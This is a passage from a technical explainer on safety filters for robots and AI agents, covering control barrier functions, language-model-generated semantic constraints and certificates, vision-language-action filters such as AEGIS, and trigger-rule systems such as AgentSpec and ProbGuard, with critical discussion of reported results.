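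A robot that accepts velocity commands and works among fixed obstacles avoids this problem while it is in the safe set, because it can always stop. At zero velocity no *h* changes, so every condition holds. Stopping no longer works once the robot is inside a forbidden region. Suppose a cup of water is on a closed laptop. When the gripper picks up the cup, the rule against water above laptops begins to apply, and the gripper is already breaking it.

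When the gripper is inside a hazard region, *h* is negative. If α is increasing for negative values too, −α(*h*) is positive and the filter has to move the gripper out. The formula α(*h*) = *h*² does not do this because it is positive even when *h* is negative. At *h* = −0.5 it would let the gripper go deeper at up to 0.25 metres per second, so a filter that uses it needs α(*h*) = −*h*² for negative *h*. Even then, two overlapping regions could require the gripper to move in opposite directions.

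A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filter can leave a system stuck at an unwanted resting point or in an endless loop, even if the original controller would always reach its goal. For example, if a policy steers a cup straight across a laptop, the cup may stop at the boundary of the safe region and stay there.

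### From "above the laptop" to a forbidden region

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a barrier-function filter for a seven-jointed Franka arm. An ordinary collision filter would treat the space above a laptop as free. Their filter also accounts for what the objects are, and they call the resulting rules semantic constraints.

A depth camera first records 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software separates and labels the objects, then stores each one as a point cloud, a set of points on its surface. GPT-4o then receives a description of the scene, the name of the object the robot is holding and the name of one other object. It classifies each of 12 spatial relationships between the two objects, such as above, under and around, as safe or unsafe. The software repeats the query for each relationship and takes the majority answer. GPT-4o also determines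 whether the arm should move more cautiously near the other object and whether it may rotate the held object.

For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that the arm must not move the cup above the laptop, should be cautious and should keep the cup upright. None of these restrictions applies to a dry sponge.

The language model provides no coordinates. The software copies the laptop's point cloud, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both point clouds. The surface is a superquadric, a family of shapes that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. A function *g* of the gripper's position equals 1 on the surface and is larger outside it, so the barrier function is *h* = *g* − 1.

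This *h* is a dimensionless number, not a distance in metres. In the simplest case, *g* is the square of the ratio of the gripper's distance from the centre to the radius. If the radius is 0.2 metres and the gripper is 0.4 metres from the centre, it is 0.2 metres from the boundary, but *h* is 3. With α(*h*) = *h*², the gripper may approach at up to 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.04 if *h* were the distance to the boundary in metres. An α that suits one barrier function may therefore be far too permissive or too strict for another. Brunke and colleagues used *h*² and *h*²/4 to demonstrate two levels of caution. In this example too, the second permits a quarter of the approach speed that the first does.

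The filter then searches 45 times a second for joint velocities that are close to the commanded ones and meet its conditions. These conditions cover the forbidden regions, collisions with objects, collisions between parts of the arm, and joint limits.

The filter limits tilting only through a penalty in the optimisation for turning the cup away from its orientation at pick-up or turning it quickly. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty because a strict limit would make it more likely that no command satisfies all the conditions. But the filter can then accept some tilt to stay close to the operator's command, so the guarantee doesn't cover spills caused by tilting. In the tests, the median turning speed was about 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge, which helps but doesn't rule out a spill, since a cup can also tip over slowly.

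### Forty trajectories without a violation

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter in eight combinations of scene and held object, with an operator steering the arm. For each method, they recorded five trajectories per combination, 40 in total. The table gives the average share of time steps with at least one constraint violation.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometry-only filter | Semantic filter |
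|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | nothing | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | cup of water | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

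The geometry-only filter prevented collisions but had no information about hazards such as water above books. In the five combinations with semantic constraints, the arm violated them 31% to 65% of the time. In the other three, the two filters did equally well.

The high percentages without a filter depend on where the operator steered and don't estimate how often people make such mistakes. In a separate user study, people moving a bottle with the arm violated constraints 5% of the time without the filter and never with it. The filter didn't slow them down, as they completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without.

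The team also tried the semantic filter with learned policies in a real kitchen, on five tasks with hazards such as putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. The filter prevented these actions too.

### What the zero counts

These tests found zero violations, but they counted only violations of constraints that the system itself had generated. If GPT-4o had failed to recognise water above a laptop as a hazard, the arm could have carried the cup over the laptop and the count would still have been zero. A laptop that the camera missed would also have no forbidden region. RoboGuard's automaton depends on its formulas in the same way.

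Brunke and colleagues separately tested how well the model generated constraints, comparing its output with a set of more than 50 correct constraints. Precision is the share of generated constraints that were correct, and recall is the share of correct constraints that the model generated.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all constraints | 29% | 78% |
| A separate prompt for each possible constraint | 60% | 99% |

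In a scene with 50 correct constraints, the single prompt would miss 11 and add about 95 unnecessary ones. Separate prompts would miss at most about one and add about 33. Missing a constraint is much more serious than adding an unnecessary one, because it leaves a hazard unguarded. Unnecessary constraints only take away space, but enough of them could block every route to the cup's destination.

The 99% is probably optimistic for new scenes, because the team kept adjusting the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data. But a model newer than GPT-4o might do better.

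### Hazards that come into view while the robot moves

Brunke and colleagues map the scene before the arm starts and assume that nothing moves except what the robot carries. A mobile robot in an unfamiliar building cannot map it beforehand, so CORE, described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, builds its barrier function as the robot drives.

A vision-language model identifies unsafe areas by pairing objects in the camera image with one of four relationships: on, near, around and between. For example, it can mark the area around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones as unsafe. Software finds the corresponding pixels and uses depth measurements to project them onto a floor grid with 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the points observed there were safe. The barrier function *h* is the robot's distance from the edge of the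 safe area, and α(*h*) = *h*/4. The robot may approach the edge at up to 1 metre per second when it is 4 metres away, and at up to 0.25 metres per second when it is 1 metre away.

The researchers ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the robot's goal led it towards a hazard that was not simply an obstacle. CORE handled 95% of the trials correctly. A version with rules that a language model had written in advance handled 55%. Simple obstacle avoidance handled 50%, completing every safe task but preventing none of the unsafe ones.

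The model failed to name a hazard in time in 3.3% of CORE's trials, and the software put the hazard in the wrong place in 1.7%. None of CORE's failures came from the barrier filter. On a real Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials.

The guarantee holds only if the system recognises a hazard before the robot enters it. The filter corrects the motion ten times a second, but the vision-language model took 4.1 seconds on average to analyse an image. Until the model finishes, the barrier function does not slow the robot down for a hazard that has just come into view.

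People nearby can also name the hazards. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a nurse might tell a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. A language model turns this instruction into an entry with an object, a minimum distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. The filter then simulates many command sequences over the next few moments and looks for a safe one close to the robot's plan. This makes it easy to combine distance and speed, for example by letting the robot go near the bed if it moves slowly.

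Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't formally guarantee lasting safety, because it looks only a short way ahead and samples the possible sequences at random. A barrier filter doesn't need to look ahead, because if *h* is valid, a permitted command exists in every later state too.

### Barrier functions written by a language model

In these systems, conventional software constructs the barrier function that the filter uses. A language model can also write the function, which is useful when distance alone is not a valid choice, as with the car. But a formula that looks right can still fail the barrier condition in some state, and proving that a candidate works is often harder than finding one. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) identifies the computation required for this proof as the main drawback of barrier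 functions learned by neural networks.

Checking a barrier function at a few points is not enough to show that it separates safe states from unsafe ones. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, had language models write functions for keeping a car in its lane. Each function had to be non-negative at zero sideways error, and zero or negative at the maximum permitted error on each side. One sample formula in the prompt was cos(π*e*/2*e*max), where *e* is the error and *e*max the maximum. It meets all three conditions, but it is also positive at four times the maximum error, when the car is far outside its lane.

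Another formula, printed as a model's output, is exp(−|*e*|/*e*max) − 1. It also meets the three conditions, but it is negative everywhere except at the exact centre of the lane, so the safe set would be a single point. The formula is probably a misprint, because the car drove identically with four generated functions, and it could hardly have done so with such a small safe set.

The researchers say that barrier functions generated by language models are unreliable. Their controller uses only the function's sign, to determine whether the car is in its lane, and runs simulations to estimate the probability that the car will stay there. An ordinary barrier filter also depends on the function's values and slope, so it needs a stronger check.

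In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes a barrier function and, where the system needs one, a controller. Software first tests the proposal at 5,000 sample points, which quickly eliminates many bad ones. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist, then looks for a state where a barrier condition fails. If it finds one, the model receives it as a counterexample and tries again. If it proves there is none, the function is valid for every state.

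Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of 100 test systems with a single prompt and 90 with the full procedure, which also showed it solutions to similar problems. ChatGPT-4o improved from 17 to 46. Both models are old now. The procedure may replace some functions, such as sines and cosines, with approximations, and the solver's proof then applies to the approximations.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact formulas and adds Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). Each of its two commands must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed the barrier function *h* = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂², which makes the safe set a disc of radius 1 around the origin. It also proposed a controller that pushes the state back towards the origin.

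This proposal requires proving that the commands stay within their limits, the starting states lie inside the safe set, the forbidden disc lies outside it, and *h* increases on the boundary. Solvers proved the first three. The last involves a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt. On the boundary, the controller raises *h* at a rate of at least 1, and the rest of the dynamics can reduce this rate by at most 0.7, so *h* increases there at a rate of at least 0.3.

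The model writes only the proof. The software fixes the statement to be proved and rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions, so the model cannot get a false claim accepted by changing the question. The system found and verified barrier functions or similar certificates for 81 of 105 test problems, 63 of them with the model's first proposal. Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods on the 51 problems that at least one of those methods could handle. The earlier methods solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results passed the exact conditions, compared with 40 for the new system.

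These proofs cover only one controller, but a safety filter has to handle any proposed command. Ames and colleagues show in their 2019 overview that if some controller keeps the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, and the gradient of *h* is non-zero on the set's boundary, then *h* is a valid barrier function on that set. The disc in the example meets these conditions, so engineers could use the same *h* to filter commands from another source.

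The search is too slow for a hazard that appears while the robot is working, so engineers would have to complete it before the robot starts. Verifying a certificate took about four minutes on average for problems with functions such as cosines, and Cao and colleagues allowed up to 40 minutes for each problem. The proof also relies on the equations and forbidden region that the engineers supply, so it cannot reveal that they have left out the laptop.

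## A collision-avoidance guarantee and the collisions that remained

A robot arm that works from camera images has to locate a forbidden region before a barrier function can keep the arm out of it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that does both. AEGIS filters the commands of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands. In most of the tests below, that model is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, and it often drives the arm into a bottle standing between the gripper and its target.

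### From a camera image to a corrected command

At the start of a task, a separate vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". An object detector searches the image for objects matching that name, and AEGIS keeps the match with the highest confidence. It then uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to turn the matched area into a point cloud. AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster of the rest, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second, fixed-size ellipsoid represents the gripper.

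The barrier function *h* measures the gap between the two ellipsoids using a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. Its value is the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If *h* is positive, the plane separates the two bodies. Suppose both are spheres, with radii of 10 and 5 centimetres and centres 30 centimetres apart. When the plane is at right angles to the line between the centres, *h* is 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 centimetres. Tilting the plane by 60 degrees reduces *h* to 30 × cos 60° − 10 − 5 = 0, and the filter would treat the spheres as touching. AEGIS therefore turns the plane as the gripper moves, so that *h* stays close to the real gap.

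The filter then looks for the command that meets the barrier condition, with α(*h*) = 10*h*, and is closest to the model's command. A gripper moving straight at the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second keeps its full speed until *h* falls to 2 centimetres. The arm can therefore work close to an obstacle, but there is little room for error in the obstacle's measured position.

### What the theorem proves and what it assumes

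The theorem states that no part of the gripper will ever collide with the obstacle, provided that:

- AEGIS identifies and locates the hazard correctly.
- The filtering of the point cloud is precise.
- The representation of the obstacle is complete, so that its ellipsoid fully encloses it.
- The gripper's ellipsoid fully encloses the gripper.

The proof also requires the two ellipsoids to be apart at the start. Earlier work showed that *h* is a valid barrier function. The filter enforces the barrier condition, so *h* never becomes negative and the ellipsoids never overlap. The gripper and the obstacle lie inside their ellipsoids, so they cannot collide.

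The proof starts from the ellipsoids. It assumes that the steps producing them from the camera image are correct, and the theorem gives no tolerance for errors in those steps. The theorem also assumes, though Hu and colleagues don't say so, that the obstacle stays still, that the arm carries out the corrected command accurately, and that a permitted command always exists.

AEGIS's own processing can violate one of the listed assumptions. It discards 20% of the obstacle's points before enclosing the rest in an ellipsoid, and the discarded points may include a mug's handle. The ellipsoid extends beyond the points it encloses, so it may still cover the handle, but this is not guaranteed.

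Hu and colleagues plot *h* during a run, and it stays positive. This result covers only hazards that the system had identified, as do the zero violations in the tests by Brunke and colleagues.

### Results on 1,600 simulated episodes

To test AEGIS, the team built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it in the arm's path. The resulting 32 scenarios each have 50 random arrangements, making 1,600 episodes. A collision does not end an episode, so a robot can knock over a bottle and still complete its task.

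When the arm could move the gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. The table shows the results when the arm could also rotate the gripper.

| Tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
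| Varied goals | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Varied objects | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Average task success rose because collisions often spoil a task, for example when the arm knocks an obstacle in front of the object it has to pick up. But success on long tasks fell by eight percentage points. Collisions still happened in about 500 of the 1,600 episodes.

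The filter took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle. This figure excludes the time needed to name and locate the obstacle. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) measured about 1.1 seconds for naming and 0.5 seconds for locating in a similar system on a laptop processor. Those delays are acceptable once per task but far too long for every command.

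### Where the remaining collisions came from

Hu and colleagues give four causes for the remaining collisions: the vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, the detector put the obstacle in the wrong place, trimming made the ellipsoid too small, or a part of the arm that the filter did not constrain hit something. They do not report how often each cause occurred, but later reruns of AEGIS allow a rough estimate.

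Zhen, Jo and colleagues (*WBAG*, 2026) gave AEGIS the obstacle's correct name from the simulator. They counted an episode as unsafe if any object not involved in the task moved by more than a centimetre. They then improved the filter in stages, ending with their own system, WBAG, which protects the whole moving arm and whatever it holds.

| Filter | Nothing disturbed | Task completed, nothing disturbed |
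|---|---|---|
| None | 21.25% | 19.00% |
| AEGIS with the correct name | 70.87% | 51.06% |
| The same with a newer detector | 72.94% | 55.56% |
| Gripper protected against all objects | 82.75% | 46.25% |
| Whole arm, but not the held object | 77.50% | 46.31% |
| Whole arm and held object (WBAG) | 97.38% | 59.38% |

AEGIS disturbed something in 29% of episodes even with the right name, so wrong names are probably not the main problem. Part of the 29% reflects the stricter count, which includes objects AEGIS never tries to avoid. A better detector helped only slightly. The large gains came from covering more objects, more of the arm, and the held object.

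Because of its wide coverage, WBAG more often disturbed nothing but left the task unfinished. This happened in 38% of its episodes, compared with 20% for AEGIS.

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured separately the collisions due to perception errors and those due to leaving parts of the arm unprotected. On SafeLIBERO, with a filter that protected only the gripper, the robot collided in 31.31% of episodes when the filter used camera images and in 21.94% when it was given the obstacle's exact shape and position. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced these figures to 25.19% and 14.44%. Perception errors therefore account for roughly ten percentage points, and the unprotected wrist and forearm for six to eight.

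The 14.44% that remain with exact geometry are there partly because the elbow and upper arm still had no protection. The count also includes any episode in which the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it.

Small errors in position reduced the filter's benefit only slightly. The centre of Agarwal and Raghunathan's fitted ellipsoid was typically off by 20.8 millimetres. When they deliberately shifted the ellipsoid by 25 millimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 millimetres it kept 72.6%. This is probably because the ellipsoids are larger than the objects inside them, which leaves some margin.

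### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar positions

Avoiding a collision can also leave the robot unable to finish its task. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter sometimes lifts the gripper higher than it went in nearly all the demonstrations used to train the model. The model has not learned what to do from there, so it may move erratically and never return to the task. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model meets in use and those in its training data. It may explain the drop on long tasks, where the arm has to pass obstacles repeatedly. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that a barrier filter can block a motion but cannot propose a route to the goal, and that this problem grows with each intervention.

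*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on a real Franka arm. The two tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, each with an obstacle blocking the direct path. The team trained versions of π0.5 on equal numbers of demonstrations that differed in the paths they took, then used a filter modelled on AEGIS. Each result in the table comes from 20 runs per task.

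| Demonstrations | Filter | Collision-free | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | no | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Direct paths | yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Paths around obstacles | yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The last three rows used the same filter and the same amount of data, so the difference in success comes from the demonstrations. This is strong evidence for the distribution-shift explanation, although it comes from only two tasks. The size of the effect also depends on the model. When another model, GR00T N1.5, was trained on direct paths, its success rate with the filter was 40% in both tasks.

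The filter was still necessary after varied training. In the sponge task, the model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in only 80% of runs without the filter, and in 50% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and adds waypoints that lead around the obstacle and back to the planned path. The filter favors commands that follow this route, but the barrier condition still takes priority. The share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 47.19% with AEGIS to 49.69%, a difference of eight episodes in 320, which could easily be chance.

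### Finding the target in the model's attention

AEGIS assumes that the obstacle it identifies at the start remains the right one and does not move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a system that drops this assumption. It uses one of π0.5's attention heads, which are components that give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. This head concentrates on the object that the arm is about to approach. KNOWS treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle, and it updates the target and the objects' positions 20 times a second.

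The researchers added a harder level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. They compared KNOWS with a filter that imitates AEGIS but receives one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Safe success, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
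|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Fixed obstacle | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was hardly better than no filter. KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter when the obstacles didn't move, but the fixed filter had exact information from the simulator.

KNOWS still depends on correct identification, which the attention head now performs. If the head concentrates on an obstacle, the filter stops preventing collisions with that obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, including the object the robot is supposed to pick up. KNOWS also protects only the gripper from collisions.

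### Correcting a motion while the model generates it

AEGIS corrects one command at a time, after the model has produced it, so it reacts only when a collision is close. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) instead corrects actions while the model is generating them. The model, π0.5, generates ten actions together by refining random noise in ten steps, a method called flow matching. After each step, the system predicts where the ten actions would take the gripper. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the system makes the smallest change that fixes this, and the model continues refining from the corrected version. The arm can so start its detour early, and the model can adapt the rest of the motion to it.

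On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 77.9% in the published translation-only results for AEGIS. Task success was 81.6%, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. On long tasks, success was 76.75%, compared with 43.75%. This fits the idea that late corrections push the model into unfamiliar positions.

The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the new system took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. The new system also seems to have had more time, which can raise task success on its own. It used 484 steps on average in one group of episodes, but Hu and colleagues stopped episodes of that type after 300. Like AEGIS, the new system constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

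### Protecting more of the arm around moving hazards

Agarwal and Raghunathan relax two of AEGIS's restrictions. They cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and the obstacle's ellipsoid follows the obstacle as it moves. To save computation, the software tracks the obstacle by following a few points in the camera image instead of running the detector again.

Tests of the filter covered six conditions, one with a still obstacle and five with one moving at 5 centimetres per second. Collisions happened in 65.62% of episodes without a filter, 35.74% with AEGIS and 27.27% with the new filter. Safe success rates were 29.35%, 44.90% and 50.43% respectively, but the difference between the two filters was not statistically significant. In runs on a small real robot arm, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements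 with the filter and 13 without it.

Agarwal and Raghunathan do not claim a guarantee for this system. The barrier condition holds only for the latest estimate of the obstacle's position, and the obstacle can move before the next one. If no command meets all the conditions, the software executes the model's original command, so the filter has no effect in the most constrained situations. KNOWS stops the arm in such cases.

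Collisions can still occur when a filter covers the entire arm. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect every link and the held object with a barrier function computed from a map of the occupied space. In their rerun of SafeLIBERO, 91.2% of episodes were collision-free, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras never captured, objects that slipped in the gripper, and flaws in the simulator's contact model. The first two violate assumptions of their proof, as a trimmed point cloud violates an assumption of AEGIS's proof.

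Fewer collisions did not lead to more safe successes in that test. The safe success rate was 52.1% for the new filter and 54.4% for AEGIS, a difference within the margin of error. *CarryOn* (2026) reports a similar result on *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a separate set of simulated tests. A version of π0.5 trained on safe demonstrations broke a safety rule in 52.6% of episodes. An adapted version of AEGIS reduced this to 37.7%, and CarryOn's filter reduced it to 6.1%. But the share of tasks completed without a violation barely changed, from 25.3% without CarryOn's filter to 25.6% with it.

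## Trigger rules for code agents, household robots and cars

A trigger rule's condition can be any test with a yes-or-no answer, so it can handle some decisions that a barrier filter can't. A barrier filter needs something to measure, such as the distance between a gripper and a bottle. When a software agent is about to pay the wrong person, the filter has no distance to measure and no slightly safer payment to substitute. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing trigger rules and applies it to code agents, household robots and cars.

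### Two rules and four responses

AgentSpec hooks into the agent's software at three points: before an action, after the agent receives the result, and when the agent announces that it has finished. At each point, it looks for rules whose event has just occurred and tests their conditions. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must be true before the response follows. Two of the rules in the paper are:

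| Part | Money transfer | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Event | the agent is about to transfer money | the state of the car or its surroundings changes |
| Condition | the recipient is not a family member | the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away |
| Response | ask the user | set the distances for following (10 metres), yielding (15), overtaking (20) and stopping before obstacles (10) |

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The condition is false, so the transfer goes through. Later, the user has a new colleague who is also called Bob, and the agent selects the colleague's account by mistake. Now the condition is true, and AgentSpec holds the transfer until the user confirms or cancels it. This works only if the code behind the condition checks the account, because comparing first names would let both transfers through.

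The driving rule runs on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The rule does nothing when the vehicle in front is 12 metres away, but when the gap shrinks to 9 metres, it changes the settings of Apollo's motion planner, which then works out how to slow down.

The 10-metre threshold is the same at every speed. By SanDRA's safe-distance formula, with the braking strengths and reaction time from the earlier example, two cars travelling at the same speed need more than 10 metres between them above about 14 metres per second, or 52 kilometres per hour. Above that speed, the rule would respond only when the gap was already too short.

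AgentSpec has four kinds of response:

- Stop ends the task.
- A set action runs a command chosen in advance, like the new distances in the driving rule.
- User inspection asks a person whether to go ahead.
- Self-examination tells the language model which rule it is about to break and has it plan a different action.

The first two are deterministic, since the same event and conditions always lead to the same response. User inspection depends on how carefully the person looks. Self-examination returns the decision to the model that made the mistake. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition, the agent then carries out the new action without a further check. Safety Chip also returns a refused action to the model, but its automaton checks every new proposal.

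### Tests on code, household tasks and driving

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three existing sets of risky cases.

| Test set | Cases | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode-Exec (code) | 750 risky requests | the agent tried to run 422 programs | 333 programs flagged |
| SafeAgentBench (household robot) | 250 dangerous tasks | hazards in 0% to 79% of tasks, depending on the category | no hazards in any of the ten categories |
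| FixDrive (Apollo) | 8 scenarios | Apollo broke a traffic rule or got stuck in each | full compliance in each |

AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The paper's claim that AgentSpec stops over 90% of unsafe code can be reproduced by excluding two of the 25 risk categories, in which the agent wrote 58 programs that turned out not to contain the intended fault. The rules flagged none of these 58, and without them the share is 333 of 364, or 91%.

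The researchers acted as the user and inspected each flagged program. They let the 58 harmless ones run and stopped the other 275. Another 31 programs ran without being flagged, most of them in a category about side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. Even if all 31 were harmful, AgentSpec and the inspectors together stopped 275 of 306 harmful programs, or 90%. But a person made the final decision on each flagged program, and a user who approves requests without reading them would stop far fewer. The test set also contains only risky requests, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

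In one household task, the robot has to fill a mug with water and pour the water onto a laptop. The robot finds the mug, fills it, picks it up and finds the laptop. The next action, pouring, triggers a rule that stops the task unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. The rules had little effect on safe tasks, where the success rate fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

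The driving scenarios included entering a junction on a red light and driving faster than 30 kilometres per hour in fog or rain. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control code and contains no language model, so these results show that the rules can steer a conventional planner but do not show whether they can control a language model that drives.

Testing the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for code and 1.11 milliseconds for household tasks, while agent runs took 25.4 and 9.82 seconds respectively. The testing times don't include the response to a triggered rule. Asking the user takes as long as the user needs to answer, and self-examination requires another call to the language model.

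### Rules written for the hazards in the test

The rules did so well partly because people wrote them for the hazards in these tests. Wang and colleagues developed the code and household rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks, with 25 rules for the 25 categories of risky code. The driving rules and the eight driving scenarios both came from FixDrive, a system for repairing a car's driving behaviour.

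The researchers used a tenth of the risky cases to develop rules and the rest to test them. This prevents overfitting to particular cases, but both parts contain the same categories of hazard. The results are good evidence that the language can express rules for known hazards and that the software enforces them. They don't show how many hazards the rules would catch in a home or company whose risks nobody has catalogued.

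How a rule treats unfamiliar objects depends on whether it lists what is allowed or what is forbidden. The pouring rule lists what may get wet, so it would protect a router that nobody had thought of, but it would also stop the robot from watering a plant that is missing from the list. A rule that names the files an agent must not delete leaves every unnamed file unprotected. The pouring rule also covers only the action called "pour", so a robot that knocked the mug over beside the laptop would not trigger it.

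### What happened when o1 wrote the rules

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model, write the rules and the code for their conditions. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For code and household tasks, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest.

For a rule set, precision is the share of interventions that were justified, and recall is the share of dangerous cases in which the rules intervened. A rule that stops every action has perfect recall but poor precision. Limiting it to the most obvious dangers makes it much more precise, but it then misses many dangerous cases.

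For household tasks, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two labels are probably swapped. Wang and colleagues also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which is the recall, and it matches 215 of the 225 dangerous tasks in the test. No whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%, but 215 justified interventions out of 303 does. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed ten dangerous tasks and intervened in 88 safe ones. If the labels are correct as printed, the rules missed about 65 dangerous tasks, or 29%.

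Some of the errors in the paper fit this reading. Given the vague guideline not to pour liquids where this could be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water plants. The rules also missed some dangers, such as putting a kettle filled with wine on the stove.

The rules for code caught 87.26% of the risky cases. Some rules failed because they followed the examples too closely. For instance, a rule to protect critical configuration files might cover only the files and folders named in the examples.

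o1 wrote the driving rules without examples, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Two of the three failures involved traffic lights. In the third, o1 applied the speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Its collision rule worked in the tests but was crude, making the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within 5 metres. Even with no reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling below about 28 kilometres per hour.

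### Estimating the risk before a rule is broken

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROBGUARD* that trigger rules like those in AgentSpec, which three of them also developed, often react too late, when a violation is imminent or has already happened. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot turns on the stove, then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. Neither action breaks the rule, but the risk grows with every minute the robot is away.

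An engineer could write an earlier trigger, such as turning off the stove whenever the robot leaves the kitchen. This would prevent the violation but also interrupt the cooking every time the robot left for a minute. ProbGuard instead estimates how likely the robot is to return in time. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) similarly turns an agent's inputs and outputs into events and estimates the probability of failure.

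ProbGuard first records runs of the agent and labels each step with a few atomic propositions. Each combination of true and false propositions is one state. ProbGuard counts how often each state followed another and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard intervenes.

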